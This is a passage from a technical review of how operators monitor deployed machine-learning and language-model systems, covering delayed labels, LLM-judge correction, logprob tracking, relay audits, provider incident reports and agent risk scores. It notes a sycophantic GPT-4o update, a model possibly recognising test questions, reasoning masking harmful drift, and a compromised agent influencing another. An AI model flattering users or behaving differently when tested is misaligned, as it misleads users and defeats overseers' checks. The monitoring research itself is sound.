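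Some labels never arrive. A lender sees whether accepted applicants repay, but if its model starts rejecting good applicants, the lender can't detect the mistake from repayment records. In fraud detection, investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. The remaining transactions stay unlabelled until customers report them, and some customers rarely read their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out.

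Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use the model's own probabilities in place of labels that have not yet arrived. If the model gives each of 100 pending transactions a 3% chance of fraud, they count as three frauds until the labels arrive. This estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities. If criminals find a new method and the true rate doubles while the model's probabilities stay the same, the interim count is still three. In their experiments, the correction recovered the share of frauds caught in some real settings but only partly corrected other measures.

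Prati and de Faria also warn against mistaking a change in how common fraud is for a change in the model. Suppose a model catches 80% of frauds and flags 1% of legitimate transactions. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, about 45% of its alerts are correct. If fraud falls to 0.5%, only 29% are correct, even though the model handles each kind of transaction as well as before. They therefore separately track the share of frauds caught and the share of legitimate transactions passed.

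### What outputs can and cannot reveal

Without labels, an operator can still monitor a model's outputs, but they are an unreliable guide to its errors. If more self-employed people apply for loans, a credit model's average predicted risk may rise even though each prediction is as accurate as before. Errors can also increase while outputs stay stable, as in the earlier example of a frozen credit model in a recession.

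The same is true of language models. A new prompt may shorten every answer without making any of them wrong, while a chatbot that keeps quoting last year's tax threshold after the threshold has changed gives wrong answers with no change in its output.

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested how well four indirect signals can detect when the evidence that justifies automated decisions has become unreliable. Each signal triggers at a fixed threshold, and the weights of the triggered signals add up to a severity score between 0 and 1.

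| Proxy signal | What it tracks | Threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score PSI | Change in the predicted default probabilities | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| Feature PSI | Change in applicants' data, such as income | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Entropy | How undecided the predictions are | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| Confidence KS | Change in how confident the predictions are | 0.15 | 1/4 |

The data were 1.37 million loans that the company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and monitored it on each later year. In some runs Solozobov added noise to three of the applicants' features, flipped some of the default labels, or did both. The results for 2013 show the pattern:

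| Scenario | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 1.029 | 1.890 | 1.000 |
| Noise added | 1.211 | 1.944 | 1.000 |
| Noise added, 20% of labels flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 1.000 |
| 25% of labels flipped | 1.029 | 1.890 | 1.000 |

Flipping a quarter of the labels did not change any signal, because the signals are calculated from the applicants' data and the model's predictions, without using the labels. Solozobov presents this result as a check of a mathematical limit. The same blind spot appeared in a companion study of about 590,000 online payments, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

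The severity score was also of little use after 2011. Ordinary changes in borrowers and lending had triggered all four signals by 2012, so the score was at its maximum whether or not Solozobov had added noise. Solozobov argues that the raw signals still distinguish added noise from natural drift, since the noise raised feature PSI by as much as 1.84. But that figure compares the same year's data with and without the added noise, and a real operator has only one version. In 2013 the noise even moved entropy and confidence KS slightly back towards normal.

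Disagreement between models might be a useful additional signal. If two models that used to agree begin to disagree, at least one may have become less accurate. Solozobov suggested this check but did not test it, and it fails if both models go wrong in the same way.

No amount of unlabelled data can remove the problem entirely. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this by imagining two worlds with identical records so far. In one, every automated decision still awaiting a label is right, and in the other every one is wrong. A monitor would give the same reading in both, so the operator can't say anything about today's error rate without assuming some limit on how much it could have changed since the latest labels.

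### Correcting machine labels with human ones

When people can label at least a few current outputs, an LLM judge or another model can label many more. The judge may be biased, so its error count can't be taken at face value. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the human labels to measure and subtract that bias. At each step, their estimate of the error rate is

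estimate = η × M + H − η × m

M is the error rate according to the judge on outputs that people haven't labelled. H is the error rate according to people on the outputs they have labelled, and m is the error rate according to the judge on those outputs. η (eta) controls how much the estimate relies on the judge.

For example, suppose a judge marks 10% of 1,000 chatbot answers as wrong. People check another 50 answers and find four errors (8%), while the judge marks six of those 50 as wrong (12%). With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 10% + 8% − 12% = 6%.

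The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, even if it scores at random. If both sets of answers are random samples of the same traffic, M and m are equal on average, so they cancel and leave the human error rate. The provider can also change the judge, provided the same version scores both sets.

The monitor averages these estimates over all steps since it started and calculates a lower confidence bound on the true average. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the baseline error rate plus a tolerance. Like the e-processes in the previous section, the bound stays valid under continual checking. A poor judge can therefore delay an alarm, but it can't raise the chance of a false alarm above the chosen limit. The operator has to set η from past data only, since choosing it after seeing the current labels could bias the estimate.

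The gain from machine labels depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and a judge catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. With one human label and 15 machine labels per step, the best weight η is about 0.58. This weight lowers the variance of each step's estimate from 0.090 to 0.051, so the 15 machine labels reduce the variance about as much as 0.8 of an extra human label would. If the judge flipped a coin instead, η = 1 would raise the variance to 0.357, and the best choice would be to ignore the judge by setting η to 0. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a more general result that, unless the judge is more accurate than the monitored model, this kind of correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

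Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering benchmark questions. They introduced harder questions from step 200. The average error rate since the start passed its limit at about step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. The machine labels therefore cut the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 220, or by 12%. In runs with no harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target of 0.15 throughout.

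A better judge sped up detection more. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and η adjusted as data accumulated, the alarm came at about step 450. With the weakest judge and η fixed at 1, it came at about step 528, hardly earlier than with human labels alone.

The stream was simulated, and the benchmark supplied a correct answer at every step. The method improves estimates when labels are scarce, but it doesn't shorten the wait for them. A bank that used it with year-old default labels would get a better estimate of last year's error rate, not the current one.

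### Choosing what people should review

Reviewers naturally look first at the most suspicious outputs. This finds more errors per hour, but it biases the estimate of the overall error rate. If people check only the answers a judge flagged, they learn nothing about the errors the judge missed.

An operator can favour important cases without introducing bias by giving every output some chance of review and correcting for the differences. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which concerns administrative records, makes the chance of review proportional to

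stakes × √(f × (1 − f))

where f is the estimated probability that a record belongs to the category being counted. Here that category could be wrong decisions. A $10,000 decision with a 10% chance of being wrong scores 3,000, and a $1,000 decision with a 50% chance scores 500, so the first is six times as likely to be reviewed. If a decision had a one-in-20 chance of review, it counts as 20 decisions in the total. The total is unbiased even if the probabilities f are poor, though it will then be less precise.

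Dividing reviews among tasks according to how much each new label improves the estimates can save labels, but the savings vary. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026), this method matched the error of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another. Monitoring each topic separately can matter more. In a simulation by Li, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same review budget.

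Deng studies how many automated decisions a fraud team should audit at random. Audits use up analysts' time, but without them the team lacks the evidence to automate anything. On one set of historical online payments, with simulated audits and labels arriving after three days, the results were:

| Share audited | Share of all transactions that people had to review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
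| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

The age of the labels matters too. In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited low-risk payments were fraudulent, and the labels were 15 days old on average. After allowing for sampling error, Deng puts the fraud rate at no more than 1.906%, which is 0.094 percentage points below the permitted 2%. If the rate could have risen by more than about 0.006 points a day since then, the audits would no longer justify automatic approval of that group.

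### When to ask for more labels

Reviewing a fixed share of requests can make detection very slow. In the earlier CUSUM example, detecting a rise in violations from 2% to 4% took about 1,450 labelled requests. If people review 1% of traffic, collecting those labels takes about 145,000 requests. The obvious remedy is to review a small share of requests normally and a much larger share when something looks wrong.

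Cao asks whether the operator should decide that something looks wrong from the labels collected so far or from the inputs, which can be observed without labelling. In Cao's design, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, but only the resulting labels can raise an alarm, so harmless input drift does not count as evidence of harm.

The main result is that a rule guided only by past labels has an unavoidable delay. If errors increase just after a review, there is no new label to reveal the increase until the next review. With a review rate of b, this adds at least about 1/b requests to the worst-case delay, or 100 requests at a 1% rate, on top of the time needed to gather evidence. A rule triggered by inputs can avoid this added delay if the harmful change also shifts the inputs.

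The proof assumes that the error rate starts at or below the acceptable limit, that requests are independent, and that the change is sudden. It also requires strict control of false alarms from the start, because limiting their average frequency is not enough. For the input-triggered rule, Cao assumes normally distributed inputs whose average shifts by a fixed amount. The result is an approximation that applies when false alarms are rare and review budgets are small.

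In experiments on US census data, the best of three label-guided rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input-triggered rule to detect harmful changes that also shifted the inputs. When errors rose with no change in the inputs, the ranking reversed. In one such test, with a review budget of 0.2%, the input-triggered rule failed to detect the change within 200,000 requests in all 500 runs, compared with two runs for the label-guided rule and 49 for a hybrid of both. The hybrid is the more sensible choice for an operator who doesn't know which kind of change to expect.

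However, harmless input drift can lead to many label requests, because the review budget in Cao's theorem applies only to normal traffic. When the income model moved from California to Washington, DC, where it made fewer errors, the input-triggered rule led to requests for more than 99.7% of all labels. For a chatbot with 12,000 answers a day, that would mean reviewing nearly all of them. An operator would have to cap the number of reviews, and the theorem does not cover how long detection would take under a cap. The theorem also assumes that each requested label arrives immediately. That may be possible when people review chatbot answers, but not when a lender has to wait to see whether borrowers default.

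## Fixed test prompts and changes made by the model's provider

Monitoring inputs for drift can create a lot of labelling work, as it did with Cao's income model, because harmless drift also triggers requests for labels. If a system answers on demand, the operator can check with less work whether the system itself has changed, by sending it the same questions again and comparing the answers.

### Separating a changed model from changed users

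Live traffic mixes changes in the requests with changes in the model. In the earlier help-desk example, the same rise in a bank's overall error rate could come from more mortgage questions or from worse answers to them. Splitting the errors by topic distinguishes these two causes, but only because the operator recorded the topic. The error rate within the topic would also rise if customers began to ask harder mortgage questions. A change in the model can also change the requests, since users will probably ask more follow-up questions if a new model gives terser answers.

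Suppose the bank keeps 500 account questions and 500 mortgage questions and sends all 1,000 to the model every week. At the baseline error rates of 2% and 10%, it should see about 60 errors. That number will stay about the same if customers change what they ask, but it will rise to about 180 if the error rate on mortgage questions rises to 34%.

| | Test answers steady | Test answers moved |
|---|---|---|
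| **Traffic statistics steady** | Probably no change, or one that neither measure covers | The system has changed in a way that current requests rarely trigger or the traffic statistics don't measure |
| **Traffic statistics moved** | Probably input drift, but possibly a change in a part of the system that the test prompts bypass | The system has changed, and users may have changed as well |

Comparing the answers question by question helps show whether a rise in errors, say from 60 to 80, could be due to chance. An unchanged system is equally likely to flip an answer in either direction. If 20 questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance is a poor explanation, because an unchanged system would flip all 20 in the same direction only about twice in a million tries. If 70 questions went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, an unchanged system would produce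 a gap that large about 8% of the time.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known use of this method, and its results are easy to misread. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. OpenAI offered the versions as separate snapshots, so the study measured a known change rather than uncovering a hidden one. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

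Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study's first version had tested only primes. Its own test on 500 composites found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

The 51.1% comes from a later version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites and supports much of the objection. The June model called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it got almost every composite right but only about 2% of the primes. Its score therefore depends almost entirely on the share of composites in the test. The March model's 84% is harder to explain as guessing. The choice of composites may account for that score, because the essay excluded numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, more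 than half of which are even.

The drop in working code came from a change in format. The June model wrapped its programs in quotation marks that display code neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's pass rate was 52% in March and 70% in June. Both measurements are correct, because the model had become better at writing code, but an operator whose software ran the raw output would still have had a real fault.

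Chen and colleagues also ran the same model version twice to measure random variation, a control that every such test needs. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the change. Comparing accuracy alone can miss such changes. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

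Repeating the tests more often helps date a change. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores over several months and found that they moved in steps, from March to April and again from June to July. A step suggests a new release, so the operator can look for one near that date.

### Calibrating the test set

Few studies of this kind report how small a change they could have detected. Kaplan (2026) addresses this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* with two checks from laboratory practice, a null test and known doses. The null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model, so any difference is noise. To measure how the instrument responds to real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and set the dose by varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all.

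Two of Kaplan's three question sets use six paraphrases of each question. A model that answers one paraphrase badly will often answer the others badly too, so Kaplan counts each group of six as one observation. A set of 180 prompts therefore provides only 30 independent observations, and an operator who counted 180 would be too confident in the result. Even so, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the LLM judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. The drift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, so an average over all the questions would have missed it.

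The most important finding for operators is that a few hundred tokens of step-by-step reasoning before answering hid most of the drift in one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until that share reached 90%. An operator who tests with full reasoning and later reduces it to save money may therefore be running a system whose behaviour the test never measured. Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

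A model may also recognise test questions and answer them differently. In Kaplan's study, the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, which is reassuring but does not rule the problem out. The study covered two small models and deliberate fine-tuning, not updates by a provider. Kaplan cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested a commercial model, ChatGPT-5, twice, two months apart, under the same name in the API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model). The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, but they did not state how precise their measurements were.

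### Tracking log probabilities

Each run of a large test set costs money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one public project, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's method sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply.

The method works because it uses probabilities instead of text. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose an update raises the probability of the most likely first token from 60% to 61%. An operator who could see only the chosen tokens would need tens of thousands of replies to detect the change. Some providers also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities (log probabilities, or logprobs), which show the change directly.

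Logprobs fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, because a provider processes requests in batches and on different chips, which alters the rounding of the arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages:

1. Send the same prompt N times in each of two periods and record the logprobs of the top tokens. In the main experiments, N is 10.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
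3. Average each token's logprob within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

If the averages for three tokens change from −1.0 to −1.3, from −2.0 to −1.9 and from −3.0 to −3.2, the statistic is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.2. A permutation test on the replies from the two periods then gives the p-value.

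To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The changes range from tiny to drastic. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants. They compared logprob tracking with a test that uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with model equality testing, which compares the text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts.

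| | Logprob tracking | Algebra questions | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.670 |
| Smallest share of weights removed that it detected well | 0.1% or less | 6% | 50% |
| Cost per year | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training small add-on matrices. In the smallest Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step. The overall detection scores for logprob tracking and the algebra questions have overlapping margins of error, so logprob tracking's advantage in cost is clearer than its advantage in average accuracy.

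The annual costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one pass through each method's prompts per hour. At that rate, logprob tracking costs $0.14 a year but takes 20 hours to collect the 20 replies needed for one test. Running a complete test every hour would raise its cost to about $2.80 a year. The other methods' costs would also rise 20-fold, so logprob tracking would still cost roughly 1/1,000 as much as model equality testing.

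Chauvin and colleagues also sent hourly requests to 189 live endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes. The rate was about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year at OpenAI, xAI and Azure, and about 1.1 at the other seven providers, which included hosts of open-weight models. Nobody has confirmed the changes. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly, and two did not reply.

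The live monitor used a much cruder rule than the laboratory test. It compared each run of 24 replies with the next and flagged a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A logprob difference of 1.0 means a token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The count of 37 therefore leaves out small updates. The rule could also miss a gradual change, because consecutive runs would always look alike.

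The method depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned logprobs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests that came through OpenRouter, which made the one-token test impossible by that route. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it from an old copy of the model.

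Even a correct alarm doesn't show that the change matters. New chips or a new software library can shift the probabilities without making any answer worse, and the statistic cannot distinguish these changes from a new model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using logprob tracking as a first alert that triggers a fuller investigation. The operator could run the 1,000 bank questions whenever the logprob test raises an alarm, and also on a slower regular schedule to catch changes that a first token doesn't reveal.

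### Auditing resold models

Many customers reach a model through a relay, a company that resells access to other companies' models. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this that needs only the text of the replies.

The method relies on the fact that models asked to pick a number, letter or colour from a list choose some options more often than others, and that these preferences differ between models. The auditor sends five such questions 1,000 times each to a trusted source, usually the developer's own API, and stores the results. The auditor then sends each question to the relay 50 times and uses a chi-squared test to compare the two sets of counts.

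Miao and colleagues combine the five p-values into one using the Cauchy combination test. The test converts each p-value into a score that is near zero for an unremarkable result and very large for a very small p-value, then averages the scores. If one question gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. The test can therefore detect a substitute model even when its answers to only one question look abnormal.

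The evaluation covered all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models analysed in detail, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time on average, and each audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. However, that average includes 15 substitutes for every honest service, so the test could still reject an honest service up to 8% of the time.

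An honest relay can also fail an audit because of its settings. Miao and colleagues kept the right model but changed its instructions or sampling settings. Even some minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt or slightly adjusting randomness, caused frequent rejections for three of the four models. With DeepSeek Flash, moderate changes such as asking for lowercase answers led to rejection at least 99% of the time. A failed audit shows that the relay behaves differently from the reference, but showing fraud requires further evidence.

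The stored reference can also go out of date if the developer updates the model, and every honest relay may then start to fail. The auditor can check for this by sending the same questions to the developer's API again. If those answers have changed too, the developer's update is the more likely cause. A relay that recognises the five questions can defeat the audit by sending only those to the genuine model.

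### What providers have reported

Several companies have published accounts of changes that made their systems worse. Readers can use the dates in these accounts to compare how long each fault lasted and which checks missed it.

| Change | In effect | Checks that missed it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: new training signals | 24–29 April 2025 | Offline tests and trials on users | OpenAI, from early usage and user feedback |
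| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025; first fix 4 September | Benchmarks, spot checks and small trial releases | Users |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | The same | Anthropic, while investigating user reports |
| Claude: compiler fault in choosing tokens | Late August – 12 September 2025 | The same | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 |
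| Codex: fault in the command-line tool | 1 October 2025 – January 2026 | OpenAI's October investigation | An outside developer |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | None, as it was a deliberate trade-off | Users |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | Code review, automated tests and staff use | Users |
| Claude Code: limits on answer length | 16–20 April 2026 | Several weeks of internal tests | Anthropic, with broader tests |

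These cases are unlikely to be typical. Companies tend to write such accounts after users complain, so changes that nobody noticed are missing.

Statistics from live users were misleading for one update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In a trial on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. Results on the fixed tests were also good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It recognised the problem on Sunday, three days after the rollout began, and changed the system prompt that night. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. At the time,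 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The Claude faults of August 2025 were hard to find because at first they affected few requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. If an outside operator had sent 500 test prompts then, about four would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to stand out even if all four answers were bad. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked two days later at 16%, or about 80 of the 500. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints.

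Follow-up requests in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. A test that ran all its prompts in one conversation could therefore have missed the fault or found it throughout its results, so tests should spread their prompts across many separate sessions. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

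Test prompts sent to Anthropic's API would have missed the 2026 Claude Code faults, which were in the surrounding product and did not affect the API. The lost-reasoning bug also appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, so a test that opened a new session each time would never have triggered it. According to Anthropic, two unrelated changes made the bug hard to reproduce at first: an internal experiment with message queuing and a change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

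The choice of test questions can affect whether a decline is detected. Anthropic told Claude Code to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Its usual tests found no decline, but when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests for each model whenever it edits this prompt. It told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes of the faults in full, and rejected suggestions that it had not been open about them.

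The fault that took longest to find was in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After users complained of a decline, OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reported several smaller problems but no single large cause. The problems included a bug in how the system constrained the model's choice of tokens and a tendency to retry tasks with ever longer time limits. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, describes a fault that OpenAI's investigation missed, in a security step that ran whenever the command-line tool started. The step shipped on 1 October 2025. On 8 January 2026, 99 days later, johnzfitch reported it as the root cause of a regression and provided benchmarks. The fault was in the tool, not the model, so test prompts sent straight to the model would not have revealed it either.

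Providers sometimes announce a problem before they can explain it. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating degraded performance in three API services, initially without giving a cause. An operator with test results from the previous day could have rerun the same prompts at once to see whether its own tasks were affected.

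## From drift signals to an updated risk profile

An alarm is evidence that behaviour has changed. Before updating the risk profile, the operator has to work out whether the change will last, whether it is for better or worse, and how much harm it could do.

### When changed behaviour means changed risk

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm:

risk = sum of (probability of each outcome × harm from that outcome)

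Suppose a bank's chatbot makes minor errors that cost customers $5 each and serious ones that cost $2,000 each.

| Situation | Minor errors | Serious errors | Expected harm per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 0.01% | $0.40 |
| More minor errors | 12% | 0.01% | $0.80 |
| More serious errors | 4% | 0.03% | $0.80 |

Both changes double the expected harm, but the rise in minor errors is far easier to detect. By the first-order estimate used earlier, a CUSUM with a threshold of 11.5 would need about 210 labelled answers to detect it, compared with about 89,000 for the rise in serious errors. The size of a drift signal is therefore a poor guide to the size of the risk. An operator who worries about rare, serious errors has to look for them directly, for example with test prompts that target them.

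Surprise is a drift signal that measures how improbable an interaction was according to a model of past behaviour. Banerjee and Raju warn against treating it as a measure of risk, because an unexpected interaction may be harmless and a predictable one harmful.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj use size and persistence to decide how seriously to take a change. Their drift signal is the distance between an agent's recent reasoning and its validated reasoning. If the signal exceeds its threshold by up to 50%, the agent goes under review, and a person reads a random sample of its recent reasoning. If the signal exceeds it by more than 50%, or the agent stays flagged for review for more than a set number of days, the agent goes into quarantine.

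In their simulation, no agent fell in the range that calls for human review, so it did not test the hardest decisions. Counting persistence in days can also mislead. The signal uses an agent's latest 100 reasoning samples, which span ten days if the agent runs ten times a day. One odd batch could therefore keep the flag active for more than a week with little fresh evidence. Counting the non-overlapping windows that exceed the threshold would be safer.

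The size and persistence of a change don't show whether behaviour has become better or worse. The measured distance is the same whether an agent's reasoning has improved or deteriorated by a given amount, so somebody has to read the samples or obtain labels to find out.

Until then, the operator should widen the uncertainty in the risk profile. Suppose an assessment estimated that 0.01% of answers contained serious errors, with a range of 0.005% to 0.02%, and the provider then replaced the model. The operator might keep 0.01% as a best guess, but the assessment no longer supports the upper limit of 0.02%, because it tested the old model.

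### What a system could do and what it has done

Static risk scores, such as MI9's Agency-Risk Index, depend only on a system's design. The index divides an agent's total points for autonomy, adaptability and continuity by 36. An agent with 5 points for autonomy, 3 for adaptability and 2 for continuity scores 10/36, or 0.28, which puts it in the second-lowest of four tiers, covering scores from 0.25 to 0.50. If engineers give it a long-term memory that raises continuity to 6, its score rises to 0.39 but its tier stays the same. An agent with all 12 points for autonomy and none for anything else scores 0.33, so it is also in this tier, even if it can move money without asking anyone.

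Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj include possible harm in their static score:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact is scored from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds from 0.5 points for reading internal data to 5 points for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. The tool score is capped at 20, which makes the maximum total 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the highest of three tiers, and those below 15.2 are in the lowest. A trade execution agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13 gets 35.2. A document indexer with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools gets only 9.2.

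The cap stops the indexer from reaching a high tier just because it has many tools. But it also gives an agent with 60 read-only tools the same tool score as an agent with four tools for irreversible transfers. Only their impact and autonomy ratings then distinguish the two agents. The business owner assigns the impact rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.

Static scores are available on the first day, before an agent has any record. But they don't change when the agent starts to misbehave. Dynamic scores fill this gap by counting what the agent has actually done. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes open-source software that keeps both kinds of score. KYA stands for "Know Your Agents". Its runtime counters cover four types of event:

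- calls to tools outside the agent's permitted set
- access to another customer's data
- policy violations
- leaks of protected data

KYA also keeps a hash of each agent's approved definition. If someone swaps the model or adds a tool that can write data, the hash no longer matches, so the operator knows the static score is out of date.

The static side of KYA scores data sensitivity by the most sensitive type of data, so adding harmless data cannot dilute the score. It adds together the points for security-related capabilities. Certain risky combinations multiply the score, but together they can at most double it, and the total cannot exceed 100. If an agent has 40 points and two combinations that each multiply by 1.5, the product of 2.25 is cut to 2 and the score is 80. An agent already at 100 can gain more dangerous capabilities without its score changing, so the operator should also keep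 a list of the factors behind the score.

Delegation makes it harder to decide which agent's score should change. In Quadri's example, a bank's loan triage agent assigns work to other agents, including one that verifies documents. The verification agent reads files from outside, and an attacker might compromise it and use it to influence the triage agent, which itself triggers no warnings. Quadri cites research in which attacks of this kind succeeded 40% to 78% of the time against undefended systems.

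KYA adds up to 25 points to the static score of an agent that delegates to risky agents, but only once it has observed a delegate. If a delegate then misbehaves, KYA also records the event against the agent that assigned the work. This makes the triage agent's record worse even if that agent did nothing wrong, so an investigator should treat the record as a list of who was involved rather than a finding of fault.

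Quadri reports that KYA detected 89% of 1,200 adversarial probes. This is evidence that KYA can detect attacks, but showing that agents with worse scores go on to cause more harm would require a different test. Raw violation counts also favour agents that make few calls. An agent with ten violations in 100,000 calls has a better record than one with two in 50, and if an agent has never used its wire-transfer tool, its clean record is no evidence of how it would use that tool.

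An operator therefore needs both kinds of score and should store them separately. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj use a fixed tier for potential harm and a changing status for current trustworthiness. They point out that if they suspended every agent whose combined score passed a limit, they could suspend the most important agents from the start because of what those agents were designed to do.

### A weighted index and the failure it hides

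RiskGate, the monitoring system by Marín and Chaudhary, condenses three measurements into a Viability Index. It first converts each measurement into a margin, the share of the permitted range that is still unused:

margin = (limit − current value) / limit

A margin of 1 means no departure from normal, 0 means the measurement has reached its limit, and a negative margin means it has passed the limit. The drift margin uses the KL divergence of transaction outcomes or tool calls, whichever is closer to its threshold. The fairness margin uses the largest gap in block rates between one customer group and everyone else, with a limit of 25 percentage points. The stability margin concerns the part of RiskGate that adjusts its own thresholds. The index is a weighted average:

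index = 0.5 × drift margin + 0.3 × fairness margin + 0.2 × stability margin

Marín and Chaudhary give the example of an agent that screens 500 loan applications, 12% of them from a minority group. At the start, the agent blocks 12% of applicants from every group. Its block rate for the minority group then rises steadily to 38%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%. They calculated these figures from their formulas and assumed rates, and did not measure them on a real or simulated agent.

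| Request | Gap in block rates | Drift margin | Fairness margin | Stability margin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 points | 0.965 | 0.792 | 0.833 | 0.887 |
| 200 | 10.4 points | 0.962 | 0.584 | 0.833 | 0.823 |
| 300 | 15.6 points | 0.960 | 0.376 | 0.833 | 0.760 |

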